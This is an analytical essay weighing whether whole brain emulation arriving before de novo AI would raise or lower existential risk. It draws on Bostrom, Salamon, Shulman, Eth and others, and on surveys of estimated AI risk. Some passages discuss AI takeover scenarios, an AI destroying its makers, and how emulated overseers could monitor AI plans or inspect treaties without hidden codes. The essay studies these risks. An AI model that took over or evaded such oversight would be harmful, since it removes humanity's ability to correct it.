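*Superintelligence 27* warns readers to "beware of brittle arguments" because Bostrom's chapter evaluates hardware and emulation through many detailed lines of reasoning. A long argument is brittle if one mistaken step can undermine its conclusion. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80% likely to be correct, the chance that all five are correct is only about 33%.

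Many of Bostrom's considerations pull in opposite directions, so his case isn't a single chain of this kind, and he stops short of a firm conclusion. When large considerations nearly cancel out, a small error in one of them can reverse the answer. If q and r are both 30% and p1 is 10%, developing emulation first lowers the total risk by about one percentage point, to 28.9%. It lowers the total by about five points if p1 is 5%, and raises it by almost three if p1 is 15%. Nobody can estimate p1 well enough to tell these cases apart, so "very unclear" seems a fair description.

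There may also be important considerations that nobody has included, as Bostrom admits about his book in its preface. *Superintelligence 27* reports a possible example from Kenzi Amodei, who discussed the chapter with Grace. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. At least one step between a newly formed star and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely hard. This obstacle is called the Great Filter. Amodei argued that an AI takeover probably isn't the filter, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. At least one way of reasoning from our existence implies that the filter is probably in our future. Other dangers would then be more worrying than we think, and AI would be less worrying.

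Amodei was arguing about computer hardware, but a lower q would also count against emulation first. If q in the example above were 15% instead of 30%, with p1 at 10%, emulation first would raise the total risk by more than four points. The argument gives less reason to lower p1, since a war among emulations that left nobody alive would be invisible from a distance. One commenter replied that an AI could likewise destroy its makers without spreading through the universe. If most AI disasters would leave no visible trace either, an empty sky is little evidence about q.

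## The case that emulation would make the second transition much safer

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made a more hopeful case for emulation in 2011, three years before Bostrom's book came out. Salamon presented it at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. MIRI (2014) lists it as joint work from their time on the staff of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

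### Two unstable worlds

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon too expects emulated researchers to go on to build AI, unless research somehow stops for good. She lists other reasons an emulation world might not stay safe: a totalitarian government could restart people from saved copies to keep their goals fixed, a clan of copies of one person could take over economically or by hacking, or long competition could erode human values.

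But Salamon thinks business as usual is unstable too. It can lead to totalitarianism, human extinction, or an intelligence explosion (runaway growth in machine intelligence) that people either control or fail to control. She treats all four outcomes as stable, meaning that a world that reaches one stays there. The question is therefore whether a world with emulation is more likely to reach a good stable state than one without it, and Salamon thinks our chances are "probably better" with emulation.

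She also mentions a mixed order, in which people use a partly controlled AI to create emulations, which then help design more advanced AI. AI is now so far ahead of emulation that this is easier to imagine than emulations arriving before any capable AI. Most of her argument would still apply, as long as the earlier AI wasn't superintelligent.

Others in the field shared her preference. The abstract for the talk *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon 2011) cites an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom believed that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AI. The abstract gives no count, and the participants were not a random sample. "A safer entrance" could also mean only that p2 is lower than q, not that the total risk is lower than q. One person who was apparently at the same workshop recalled that everyone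 there had wished for emulation first, but mainly because they feared a sudden AI takeoff, not because they were optimistic about emulation.

Shulman described the general opinion more cautiously in an online comment from around that time. He wrote that people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, agreed that emulation first would probably be better, but that further analysis might overturn this judgement. His reason for the preference was that a singleton based on emulations seemed more likely to go well than an AI whose builders had aimed for ease of development instead of safety. That compares a fairly good emulation outcome with a fairly careless AI project, so a different comparison could reverse the judgement.

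In a mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) summarises two or three years of discussion at the same two institutes and likewise reports that most of their conclusions favoured emulation. Much of his argument concerns the first transition, which he expects to be gradual enough for society to police. He also divides the problem of safe AI into a "deep" part and a "messy" part. The deep part is finding a motive that would remain safe in situations nobody has thought of. The messy part is ensuring that designers want to build it in properly, despite competition and ordinary human bias, and that they do so without serious bugs. Emulations might help with the deep part by giving researchers more time to think, and with the messy part by making coordination easier.

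### Overseers who could keep up

Bostrom gives little weight to the narrower gap between AI and its overseers if emulations are only fast and numerous. He gives it more weight if they are also somewhat smarter than biological humans, or at least copies of the most capable ones. The world would then have the same advantages he expects from biologically enhancing human intelligence.

The abstract of Salamon's talk applies the point to monitoring. Suppose an AI takes one hour to write a plan that a biological human would need 1,000 hours to check, or about six months of full-time work. The people waiting for the plan would be tempted to skip the check. One emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could finish it in an hour. So could a hundred copies running at ten times human speed, if they could divide the plan into separate parts.

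Speed helps less when the difficulty lies in understanding. A thousand copies of someone who can't follow a proof still can't follow it, and Bostrom warns that the gap between emulations and AI could remain wide. Copies also tend to share blind spots. If each reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten, three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would all miss only one in a thousand, while three copies of the same reviewer might still miss one in ten. Good oversight would therefore require scanning many different people, even if a few of them could do most of the paid work.

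### More thinking for each unit of computing

Salamon cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The point is that faster computers let people build powerful systems with less understanding. Bostrom shares this worry. With enough computing power, programmers can generate many candidate programs and keep the ones that work, and he thinks this may produce designs that are harder to control than carefully engineered ones.

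Emulations would speed up along with the computers they run on, so from their point of view, computers would stop getting faster. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a 30-day training run would seem to last 82 years, which is a strong reason to think carefully before starting one. Because thinking would become more plentiful relative to computing power, Salamon expects AI designers to rely on deep theoretical understanding instead of brute force. If people understand an AI well, they are more likely to notice that its goals are wrong before it becomes powerful.

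This mechanism doesn't require the most safety-minded project to win a race. Careless projects would also have cheap intellectual labor and comparatively slow computers, so the AI they built might be better understood too.

But the incentive could fail in several ways. Biological humans would still experience computers as fast, so a rival company that employed them would have no new reason to change its methods. Emulations could also start many training runs at once and switch themselves off while they waited. And Salamon points out that people could apply brute force to emulated brains, trying out variations as evolution did on biological ones, then filling all the available hardware with copies of whichever version worked.

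The mechanism is probably weaker now than when she described it. In 2011, nobody knew how to build highly capable AI, so emulated researchers might have found a well-understood method before anyone found a crude one. Developers now build the leading models through enormous training runs that they only partly understand. Emulations created in the next few decades would already have a method that worked, and would need a reason to abandon it.

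### Easier coordination, or a single power

In an arms race, a project that spends time on safety risks losing to one that doesn't. Salamon thinks emulation could ease this pressure, partly because emulations would be similar enough to humans that people could prepare institutions for them. She also suggests that emulations would think more about the long term, since they could live indefinitely. They would have seen one radical technology arrive in their own lifetimes, so they might take the next one more seriously. But people who had lived through a frightening transition unharmed might decide that the warnings had been exaggerated.

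A better reason to expect coordination is that copies of one person would start with the same memories and aims. *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman thinks their unusual ability to work together might increase the danger that human values would be overridden, but he also sees possible benefits. He had also given a talk on using emulations to manage collective problems, including the pressure to cut corners on AI safety. Laboratory staff who could all trust one another might find it easier to keep an agreement to slow down, but also easier to cheat on one.

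To illustrate how far control over emulations could go, Salamon cites Foucault's account of the Panopticon, an arrangement that makes people's behaviour predictable as a group even if each individual's isn't. Managers could test an emulation, restart her, test her again, and then give her a narrow role they knew she would perform reliably. Salamon calls this kind of control dystopian and says moral objections might prevent anyone from using it.

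If one group used emulations to become a singleton, it could end the race. Bostrom points out that its research team would then have unlimited time to work on the control problem. No other mechanism could reduce p2 as much. But totalitarianism is one of Salamon's stable outcomes, so a singleton would lower p2 but probably raise p1.

Such a trade could still be worthwhile. Suppose q is 40% and, without a singleton, p1 is 10% and emulations remove 30% of the AI risk. The total risk is then 35.2%. If a singleton doubles p1 to 20% but removes 90% of the AI risk, the total falls to 23.2%. But if q is 20%, the total is 22.6% without a singleton and 21.6% with one, so AI first is safer than either, at 20%.

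### What a head start is worth

Salamon's most striking argument concerns the time that a leading project could gain. She notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the nuclear bomb. If a project had the same lead in emulation and enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 1,000 years for every calendar year. The project would have

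4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

in which to design safety measures. Bostrom imagines a shorter lead and faster emulations. Six months at 100,000 times human speed gives 50,000 subjective years before any rival emulations appear, and copies could work on different parts of the problem at the same time.

The table shows that these figures depend strongly on the length of the lead and the speed of the emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an early emulation on present hardware would run at most five times as fast as a human, which is the lowest speed in the table.

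| Lead over rivals | 5 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5 months | 8 years | 83 years | 8,300 years |
| Six months | 2.5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| Four years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years | 400,000 years |

At five times human speed, emulations could do two and a half years of work in Bostrom's six months. That would be useful, but a project could gain as much by starting its safety work two years earlier.

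Running emulations faster also means the same hardware can run fewer of them. If the computing power an emulation needs rises in proportion to speed, computers that can run 1,000 emulations at human speed can run only ten at 100 times human speed. A team of 100 running at Bostrom's figure of 100,000 times human speed would need enough hardware for ten million emulations at human speed. A project that made the first emulation as soon as computers could barely run one would have far less. Large head starts are more likely if scanning or neuroscience holds up emulation while hardware keeps improving. But with that much spare hardware, there could be many fast emulations almost immediately, which might make the first transition more dangerous.

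The calculations above also assume that thinking is the only thing the team needs to do. Computers and laboratory equipment would not run any faster for emulations, so they would have to wait for experiments. If a fraction e of the work must happen in real time and emulations do the rest k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / [e + (1 − e)/k]

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With k at 1,000 and e at 10%, the project goes about 10 times faster instead of 1,000 times. Salamon's four-year lead would then equal about 40 years of ordinary research instead of 4,000, and Bostrom's six months would equal about five years instead of 50,000. Making the emulations faster would hardly help, because they would already spend nearly all the calendar time waiting.

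The value of a head start therefore depends on how much AI safety research relies on experiments. If the research is like pure mathematics, a patient team could make enormous progress with little equipment. But much current safety research involves training models and testing how they behave. Slow computers would delay this work as well as discourage brute force. Emulations could reduce the waiting by choosing experiments more carefully or using smaller models, but they probably couldn't eliminate it, since they would eventually have to test their theories on a real system.

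Bostrom also assumes that the emulations are cooperative, patient and focused on safety, and that nobody disturbs them. Fifty thousand years is about ten times as long as recorded history, and nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane or keep its values for even a small part of that. Managers could restart the researchers from saved copies, but the restarted researchers would have to relearn their discoveries from notes.

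A head start could solve one problem that AI safety researchers face today. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't learn how to make an AI safe without also learning how to make AI more powerful. If that knowledge gets out, it helps everyone else build AI, but researchers who keep it secret are too isolated to solve the safety problem. An emulation project could copy its staff until it had a whole research community inside one secure building. This community would be less varied than its size suggested, but much larger than any secret project could otherwise be.

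### AI builders would speed up too

In a 2012 online exchange, Vladimir Nesov questioned how much emulation would change if no careful group controlled it. He was arguing with Wei Dai about whether to encourage open research on the theory of safe AI before emulations arrived. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory because he thought it helped people build dangerous AI as much as safe AI, and he preferred to wait for emulation or a way to make humans more intelligent.

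Nesov agreed that a safety project that dominated emulation could have thousands of subjective years for research, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years if it had to finish before emulation. But he objected that AI builders would get more time as well. He saw a race between safe and dangerous AI, and thought that speeding up both sides would not change which was likely to win.

Suppose that in any year of work at human speed, there is a 1% chance that someone completes a safe superintelligence and a 3% chance that someone completes a dangerous one. Whichever comes first decides the future. The dangerous one will come first three times out of four, so q is 75%. If emulations make everyone 1,000 times faster, the wait will typically be days instead of decades, but the dangerous one will still come first three times out of four, so p2 equals q and r is zero. With p1 at 10%, developing emulation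 first raises the total risk from 75% to 77.5%.

The odds are much better while a careful project has emulations and its rivals don't, because its safety researchers are fast and everyone else is still working at human speed. The next table gives the values of r for the same illustrative race, assuming that the leader's emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and work only on safe AI. When the lead ends, rivals catch up completely and the odds return to three to one.

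| Share of safety work that must happen in real time | r with a six-month lead | r with a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 36% | 94% |
| 10% | 4% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 4% |

Six months is enough to remove nearly all the danger if safety research needs only thought, but removes only 4% of it if a tenth of the work must happen in real time. These values of r assume that the leader is careful and keeps its lead, so a realistic estimate has to allow for the chance that either assumption is false.

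Dai thought the chance of a good leader was better than Nesov supposed. He argued that safe AI is much harder to build than AI in general, so a safety project competing before emulation needs a large advantage in researchers and computing power. In a race for emulation, careful and careless projects would be trying to build the same thing, so a careful one might need only a small lead. He added that even if the group that came to dominate emulation had not started out focused on safety, it would have no strong reason to hurry towards AI. It would already have most of what AI could provide, so it could take time to think and might decide that safe AI was the best way forward.

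Nesov replied that a safety project was still unlikely to gain more resources than all its competitors combined. He also thought a dominant group might rush ahead through "natural stupidity", and he saw this as a reason to develop enough theory beforehand to make deliberate delay respectable.

Dai is right that the later race would be fairer, but a fair race doesn't favour careful projects. If only one in ten of the serious competitors is careful, a careful one will win about one time in ten. Even if the winner always went on to dominate emulation and then removed 90% of the AI risk, r would be just 9%. Dai's point about the lack of hurry is more important, because it would also apply to winners who had never thought much about safety. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some group comes to dominate, and half of such groups wait long enough to remove 90% of the risk. Then

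r = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18%

If p1 is 10% and r is 9%, developing emulation first is safer when q is above about 55%. If r is 18%, that threshold falls to about 38%. A 40% chance of domination may be too high. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use that position to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

Someone could share Nesov's doubts about the later race and still prefer emulation first. He put the chance of never getting a safe AI at something like 95% if people researched it before emulation, and 97% if they didn't. If q were 95% and p1 were 10%, emulation first would break even by reducing the AI risk by only about 0.6%. Removing 4% of the AI risk would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to about 8%.

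His objection also leaves out the worlds in which nobody dominates but emulations change the kind of AI that people build. In the case where r is 18%, no dominant group holds back in 80% of worlds. If better monitoring and a turn towards theory reduce the AI risk in those worlds by a fifth, r rises to 34%. If emulated programmers instead help careless AI projects more than they help safety research, and the risk in those worlds rises by a fifth, r falls to 2%. Emulated researchers would need someone to pay for their computers, and companies racing to build AI would probably be among the highest bidders.

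## The case that the emulation transition is itself too dangerous

Emulations can help with AI only if the world survives their arrival. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, expects that it would, and thinks the later shift to de novo AI would be a much bigger risk because mistakes with emulations would be easier to survive. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might still be safe. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies. Because the brain is messy and hard to improve, a dangerous emulation would probably gain intelligence slowly enough for people to stop it.

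These points are reassuring about a single faulty or malicious emulation. But accurate copies of decent people could also cause a catastrophe, by fighting over computers or by competing until little of what they valued was left. p1 counts only permanent damage, so it includes only part of this danger.

### Theft and war

An emulation would be a file, so a thief could gain a skilled worker by copying it, perhaps without the owner noticing. Computers would be just as tempting to steal, because anyone who seized a data centre could run copies of himself on it. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) links the danger of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in processor time. Emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between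 states if processor time is easy to steal, because a government that could lose most of its workforce to hackers overnight would have a strong reason to attack first.

Security also affects whether developers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that open development would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They see some reason to expect good security, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software. But nobody can withdraw software once it is public, so a mistake about security would be hard to correct. Openness would also shorten the head start that might give a careful project time for AI safety work, so it could raise p2 while lowering p1.

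Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A large and varied first generation would presumably be harder for any one person to dominate. But Bostrom expects emulation to arrive most abruptly if many brain scans already exist when a working neuron model is developed.

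Most thefts and wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, and stored copies of engineers and doctors might help them. A war would count toward p1 if it killed everyone capable of rebuilding, or if the winner set up a permanent tyranny. Emulation could make a lasting tyranny more likely, partly because some armies might no longer fear death.

### Groups of copies that accept deletion

Shulman expects groups of self-sacrificing copies, which he calls "superorganisms", to be very productive. They could save an emulation when she was most alert, make a copy of her for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. They could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the copies that learned best. Emulations who wanted to go on living would object to both practices.

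In Shulman's account, competition would favour groups of emulations that didn't object to being deleted. Employers would copy good workers until wages fell to the cost of running them, and emulations who refused deletion could no longer afford the hardware they ran on. A country could protect them by law, but if economies without such laws doubled within weeks, that country would soon be too weak to defend itself.

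The idea would need to appeal to only a few people, because their copies could fill the world. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledges that this falls short of agreeing to die so that a sibling copy can carry on. But soldiers already risk their lives for their countries, and a soldier might do so more readily if other copies of her could take up her life's projects.

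Shulman illustrates the military danger with two powers that have weapons of mass destruction. An attacker could destroy the other side by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. People who cared about their own survival would see this as a disaster. A superorganism could restore its lost members once it had built new hardware with the spoils, so it might see the losses as no worse than routine deletion, in which case deterrence would fail. Biological humans killed on either side could not be restored, because they would have no backups. The example assumes that the victim has no backups hidden elsewhere, since otherwise the attacker couldn't be sure of destroying it.

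A tyranny run by copies might also last much longer than a human one. Dictators die, and their officials grow old or change their minds. A regime could keep its officials loyal by restarting them from saved copies, and Shulman points out that it could assign one such copy to watch every other resident. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2022) warns in *Whole brain emulation* that digital people, who would not age or die, could lock in a society's values for a very long time. Permanent tyranny is probably the danger of emulation with the clearest path to an irreversible loss, because a regime could use copying both to staff itself and to stay in power.

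But Shulman argues that the same loyalty could prevent catastrophes. Copies could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons, or a liberal constitution, as reliably as they could serve a dictator. They could also make treaties easier to keep. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, and run them inside open-source software that protected them from tampering. The inspectors would be limited to short, public messages, which would leave no room for hidden codes. Regular resets to a saved state would make them forget any military secrets they had seen. Each country could then admit inspectors everywhere without helping a future attacker.

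Shulman suggests that such a treaty could grow into a singleton. He concludes that tightly coordinated copies would increase the danger of a singleton with bad values but reduce the danger of unrestrained competition. Such inspectors could presumably also enforce limits on AI, which would lower p2.

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that these groups would grow so large. People in the same team or firm often share values closely, but people in the same nation do so much less, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies who did different jobs would learn different things and might be hard to merge back into one mind, so a group that kept returning to a single version would innovate less. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. An emulation could even agree, before being copied,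 that the copy's life would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself.

This is a good reason to doubt that market competition alone would produce one group that ruled the world. It is less reassuring about governments, because a dictator who had already defeated his rivals wouldn't need to innovate faster than anyone, so he could keep resetting his police.

### Minds altered to make them smarter

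Programmers could make an emulation smarter by trial and error, without understanding how her brain worked. But it is much easier to test whether a mind has become better at mathematics than whether it still cares about the same things. If each round of changes had a 1% chance of damaging her values without anyone noticing, her values would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds intact.

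Shulman expects most such changes to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill. Anyone running the experiments would have to be comfortable creating and deleting large numbers of damaged people, and so may not be the best judge of whether a mind's values are still sound. Salamon warns that once editing starts, brains "can become inhuman fast." Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports a similar worry from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with existential risk. Tallinn suggested there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations who weren't quite human. If giving up part of their humanity gave them some other advantage, they might set off a takeoff of their own.

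Eth replies that emulations would want to avoid becoming people they didn't want to be. That would probably make them careful at first, but a mind already altered by earlier changes would make each new decision. They could reduce the danger by waiting a long time between rounds of changes, so that each improved generation could study itself first. Or they could stop once they were somewhat smarter than biological humans and turn to designing safe AI. Either plan would work only if everyone with the technology held back, because a rival who continued would overtake them. This is a reason to keep emulation under tight control, contrary to Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative preference for openness.

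There may also be no careful way to make an emulated person substantially smarter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that small chemical changes already alter personality, and this would be a far larger intervention. It also suggests that the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose makers controlled its design.

A superintelligence that began as a person might keep some of her values and lose others. It could create a future far better than extinction but far worse than the one people might otherwise have had. If enough value were lost, this would be an existential catastrophe. It would count toward p1, even though a superintelligence caused it, because it would happen before anyone built de novo superintelligence.

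### One person with too much power

Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, opened the workshop Wiley describes by asking whether a single uploaded bad actor could become something like a god who ruled everyone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also describes an uploaded human as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. But the paper objects to the partial results of emulation research, and says the dangers of a finished emulation would probably be well worth accepting, given the risk from AI.

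Eth doubts that the first emulation could take over immediately, because the world already had seven billion minds with human-level intelligence and none had managed it. This argument is persuasive for one emulation running at human speed, but less so for a person who could make a million copies of herself, all starting with the same aims.

How many copies she could make would depend on the available hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, so 1% of those chips could run about 20. She would have to seize much of the world's computing power before she could make an army of copies. If emulation arrived when computers were 1,000 times more powerful, 1% of the chips could run about 20,000. This supports the view that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, but it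 isn't close to ready, so an early, slow transition may no longer be possible.

People could also choose carefully whom to scan. Eth expects most people to prefer candidates who are more ethical than themselves, especially while the technology is new and the public is debating it. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) considers uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, to limit the harm if one emulation behaved unexpectedly badly. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. These tests could reveal more about an emulation than about a biological person, because examiners could offer copies the same bribe in a hundred ways and no copy would remember the other attempts.

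But psychologists' experience is with humans in human circumstances. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy in a situation so unlike anything people have faced, and warns that an imperfect one might be effectively drunk or insane. The pool of candidates would also be unusual, because scanning would kill them, at least temporarily, and many sensible and kind people would decline.

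The more basic problem is that screening only protects against people who go through it. Koene's bad actor might own the laboratory, or steal the software and scan himself. Good computer security and competent police would do more to stop him than psychiatric screening. If they failed, the world could recover from even enormous crimes. But if he took power, his subjects could not wait for him to die of old age, and he could use copies of himself as guards.

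### Values that competition wears away

Competition could ruin the future even without war or crime. Shulman describes a market in which even a modest productivity gain decides which emulations can pay for their hardware. The pressure to adopt an alteration that made emulations more productive could be irresistible, even if it risked insanity or changed values. He cites Bostrom's warning that happiness, humour and even conscious experience might largely disappear in this way.

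Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* uses Hanson's book *The Age of Em* to work out which values such a market might favour. Emulations who refused to create short-lived copies would lose work to those who agreed, so later generations might care more about the survival of their copy clan than about the survival of any individual. They would also tend to think that a life with little leisure was well worth living. If children adapted to the new world more easily than adults, countries ruthless enough to scan children could gain an advantage.

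Other pressures would be more benign. Oesterheld notes that smarter people tend to be more cooperative, patient and law-abiding. Most emulations might also have a mental age of at least 40 or 50, and people of 50 tend to support war less than young people do. He thinks all these arguments together should change anyone's probabilities only slightly, and he tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does.

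Eth admits that market forces would probably outweigh any early preference for ethical people. Also drawing on Hanson, he expects that profitable workers would make fewer mistakes and prepare better for big disasters, but that their employers might neglect safeguards and be in a tighter race to build AI, which would leave researchers less time to be careful.

This kind of loss would be gradual, so people could reverse it as long as someone still had the power and the desire to. It would become permanent once nobody minded any more, or once competitors had spread through space beyond the reach of any government. Shulman mentions colonisers who evolve to use almost all the resources they find to colonise faster, leaving little for lives worth living. If de novo AI followed emulation within a year or two, competition might not have had time to change values much, but there would also be less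 time for AI safety work.

Preparation could do most to prevent the slow dangers. Earlier emulations of simple animals would give society some warning, as 80,000 Hours notes. Emulations would also resemble humans closely enough for lawmakers to plan for them, as Salamon argues. Lawmakers could decide in advance who may copy emulations, who owns the computers they run on and which alterations are illegal. Laws against harmful alterations would be much harder to pass once whole industries depended on those alterations, and the laws would need wide international support, for the reasons Shulman gives.

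However, governments may not use the warning. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists failed uploads, poor security and the mistreatment of conscious emulations among the problems that need early attention. It also reports that much of neuroscience remains sceptical of emulation, partly because of its association with science fiction. Legislators whose scientific advisers share this scepticism could easily wait until someone had emulated a mouse before acting.

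### How high p1 can be

There seems to be no published estimate of p1. Shulman, Salamon and Eth describe the dangers without giving probabilities. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that emulations reduce existential risk by ten percentage points in worlds where they are very valuable for safety, a figure it calls generous. But it doesn't consider whether emulation might have additional downsides.

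Without an estimate, the best we can do is calculate how high p1 could be before emulation first stopped being the safer order. Solving the break-even condition for p1 gives

p1 < (q − p2) / (1 − p2)

If q is 10% and emulation halves the later risk to 5%, the ceiling on p1 is 5/95, or about 5.3%. At that ceiling, emulation would ruin about 53 worlds in 1,000 and AI would ruin about 47 of the remaining 947, for a total of 100, the same number that AI first would ruin. If q is 60% and p2 is 30%, the ceiling rises to 30/70, or about 43%. Emulation could then ruin about 429 worlds in 1,000 and AI another 171, for a total of 600, which again equals the number that AI first would ruin.

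The table gives the ceiling on p1 for other estimates of q and of the proportional reduction r.

| AI-first risk (q) | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 18.4% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 13.0% | 31.0% | 42.9% | 57.4% |

A 5.3% ceiling on p1 is low when five separate dangers contribute to it. If war, tyranny by copies, altered minds, a single ruler and economic competition each had an independent 1% chance of causing permanent ruin, p1 would be 4.9%, just under the ceiling. At 2% each, it would be 9.6%, far above the ceiling. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of permanent tyranny from a 2% chance. With q at 60%, each danger could have a chance as high as 10%, and p1 would still be only 41%.

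The dangers are not independent. Better computer security would make theft, war and a takeover by one person less likely. A singleton could end both war and harmful competition, but it would make permanent tyranny more likely. These links make it even harder to show that p1 is below 5%. The replies about screening, preparation and warning don't come close to showing it, because they all depend on people using the opportunities emulation would give them. Someone who puts q at 10% and r at 50% therefore has good reason to consider emulation too dangerous to come first.

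A person who puts q at 60% can accept much more danger from emulation, but she gains little if p1 is close to its ceiling. With p1 at 40% and p2 at 30%, the total risk is 58%, two percentage points lower than with AI first.

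## How large the risk is if AI comes first

If emulation has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, someone who thinks AI without emulation would carry a 4% risk should prefer AI first, however helpful emulations might be afterwards. If they put that risk at 75% instead, they should prefer emulation first if it would make AI just 2% safer. Published estimates of existential risk from AI cover this range, but few are estimates of q, and some need considerable adjustment before they can go into the formula.

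### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known figure comes from autumn 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon".

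Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions adopt the viewpoint of people who already fear existential risk. AI Impacts has itself found that seemingly minor changes in wording shift the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers which found that existential risk was not their main concern about AI. That doesn't contradict the 5%, since a researcher can give extinction one chance in twenty and still worry more about harms she expects next year. Opinion may also have changed since the 2023 survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving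 systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though that preference can't be converted into a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). It asked how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

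Superforecasters have usually been less worried than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later debate between worried and sceptical forecasters. The two groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe and barely moved. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, with a median of 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. That question counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so part of the disagreement was about dates and definitions.

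Some people who build AI now publicly estimate the chance that it kills everyone. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% over the next ten years (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, without giving a timeframe, and called this "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

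Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that such numbers have no data behind them and make a wild claim seem authoritative. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, suspects the opposite bias. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press. Shendruk is right about the data, because no one has developed a superintelligence yet. But the numbers record what informed people believe, which is better than nothing when a decision has to rest on somebody's beliefs.

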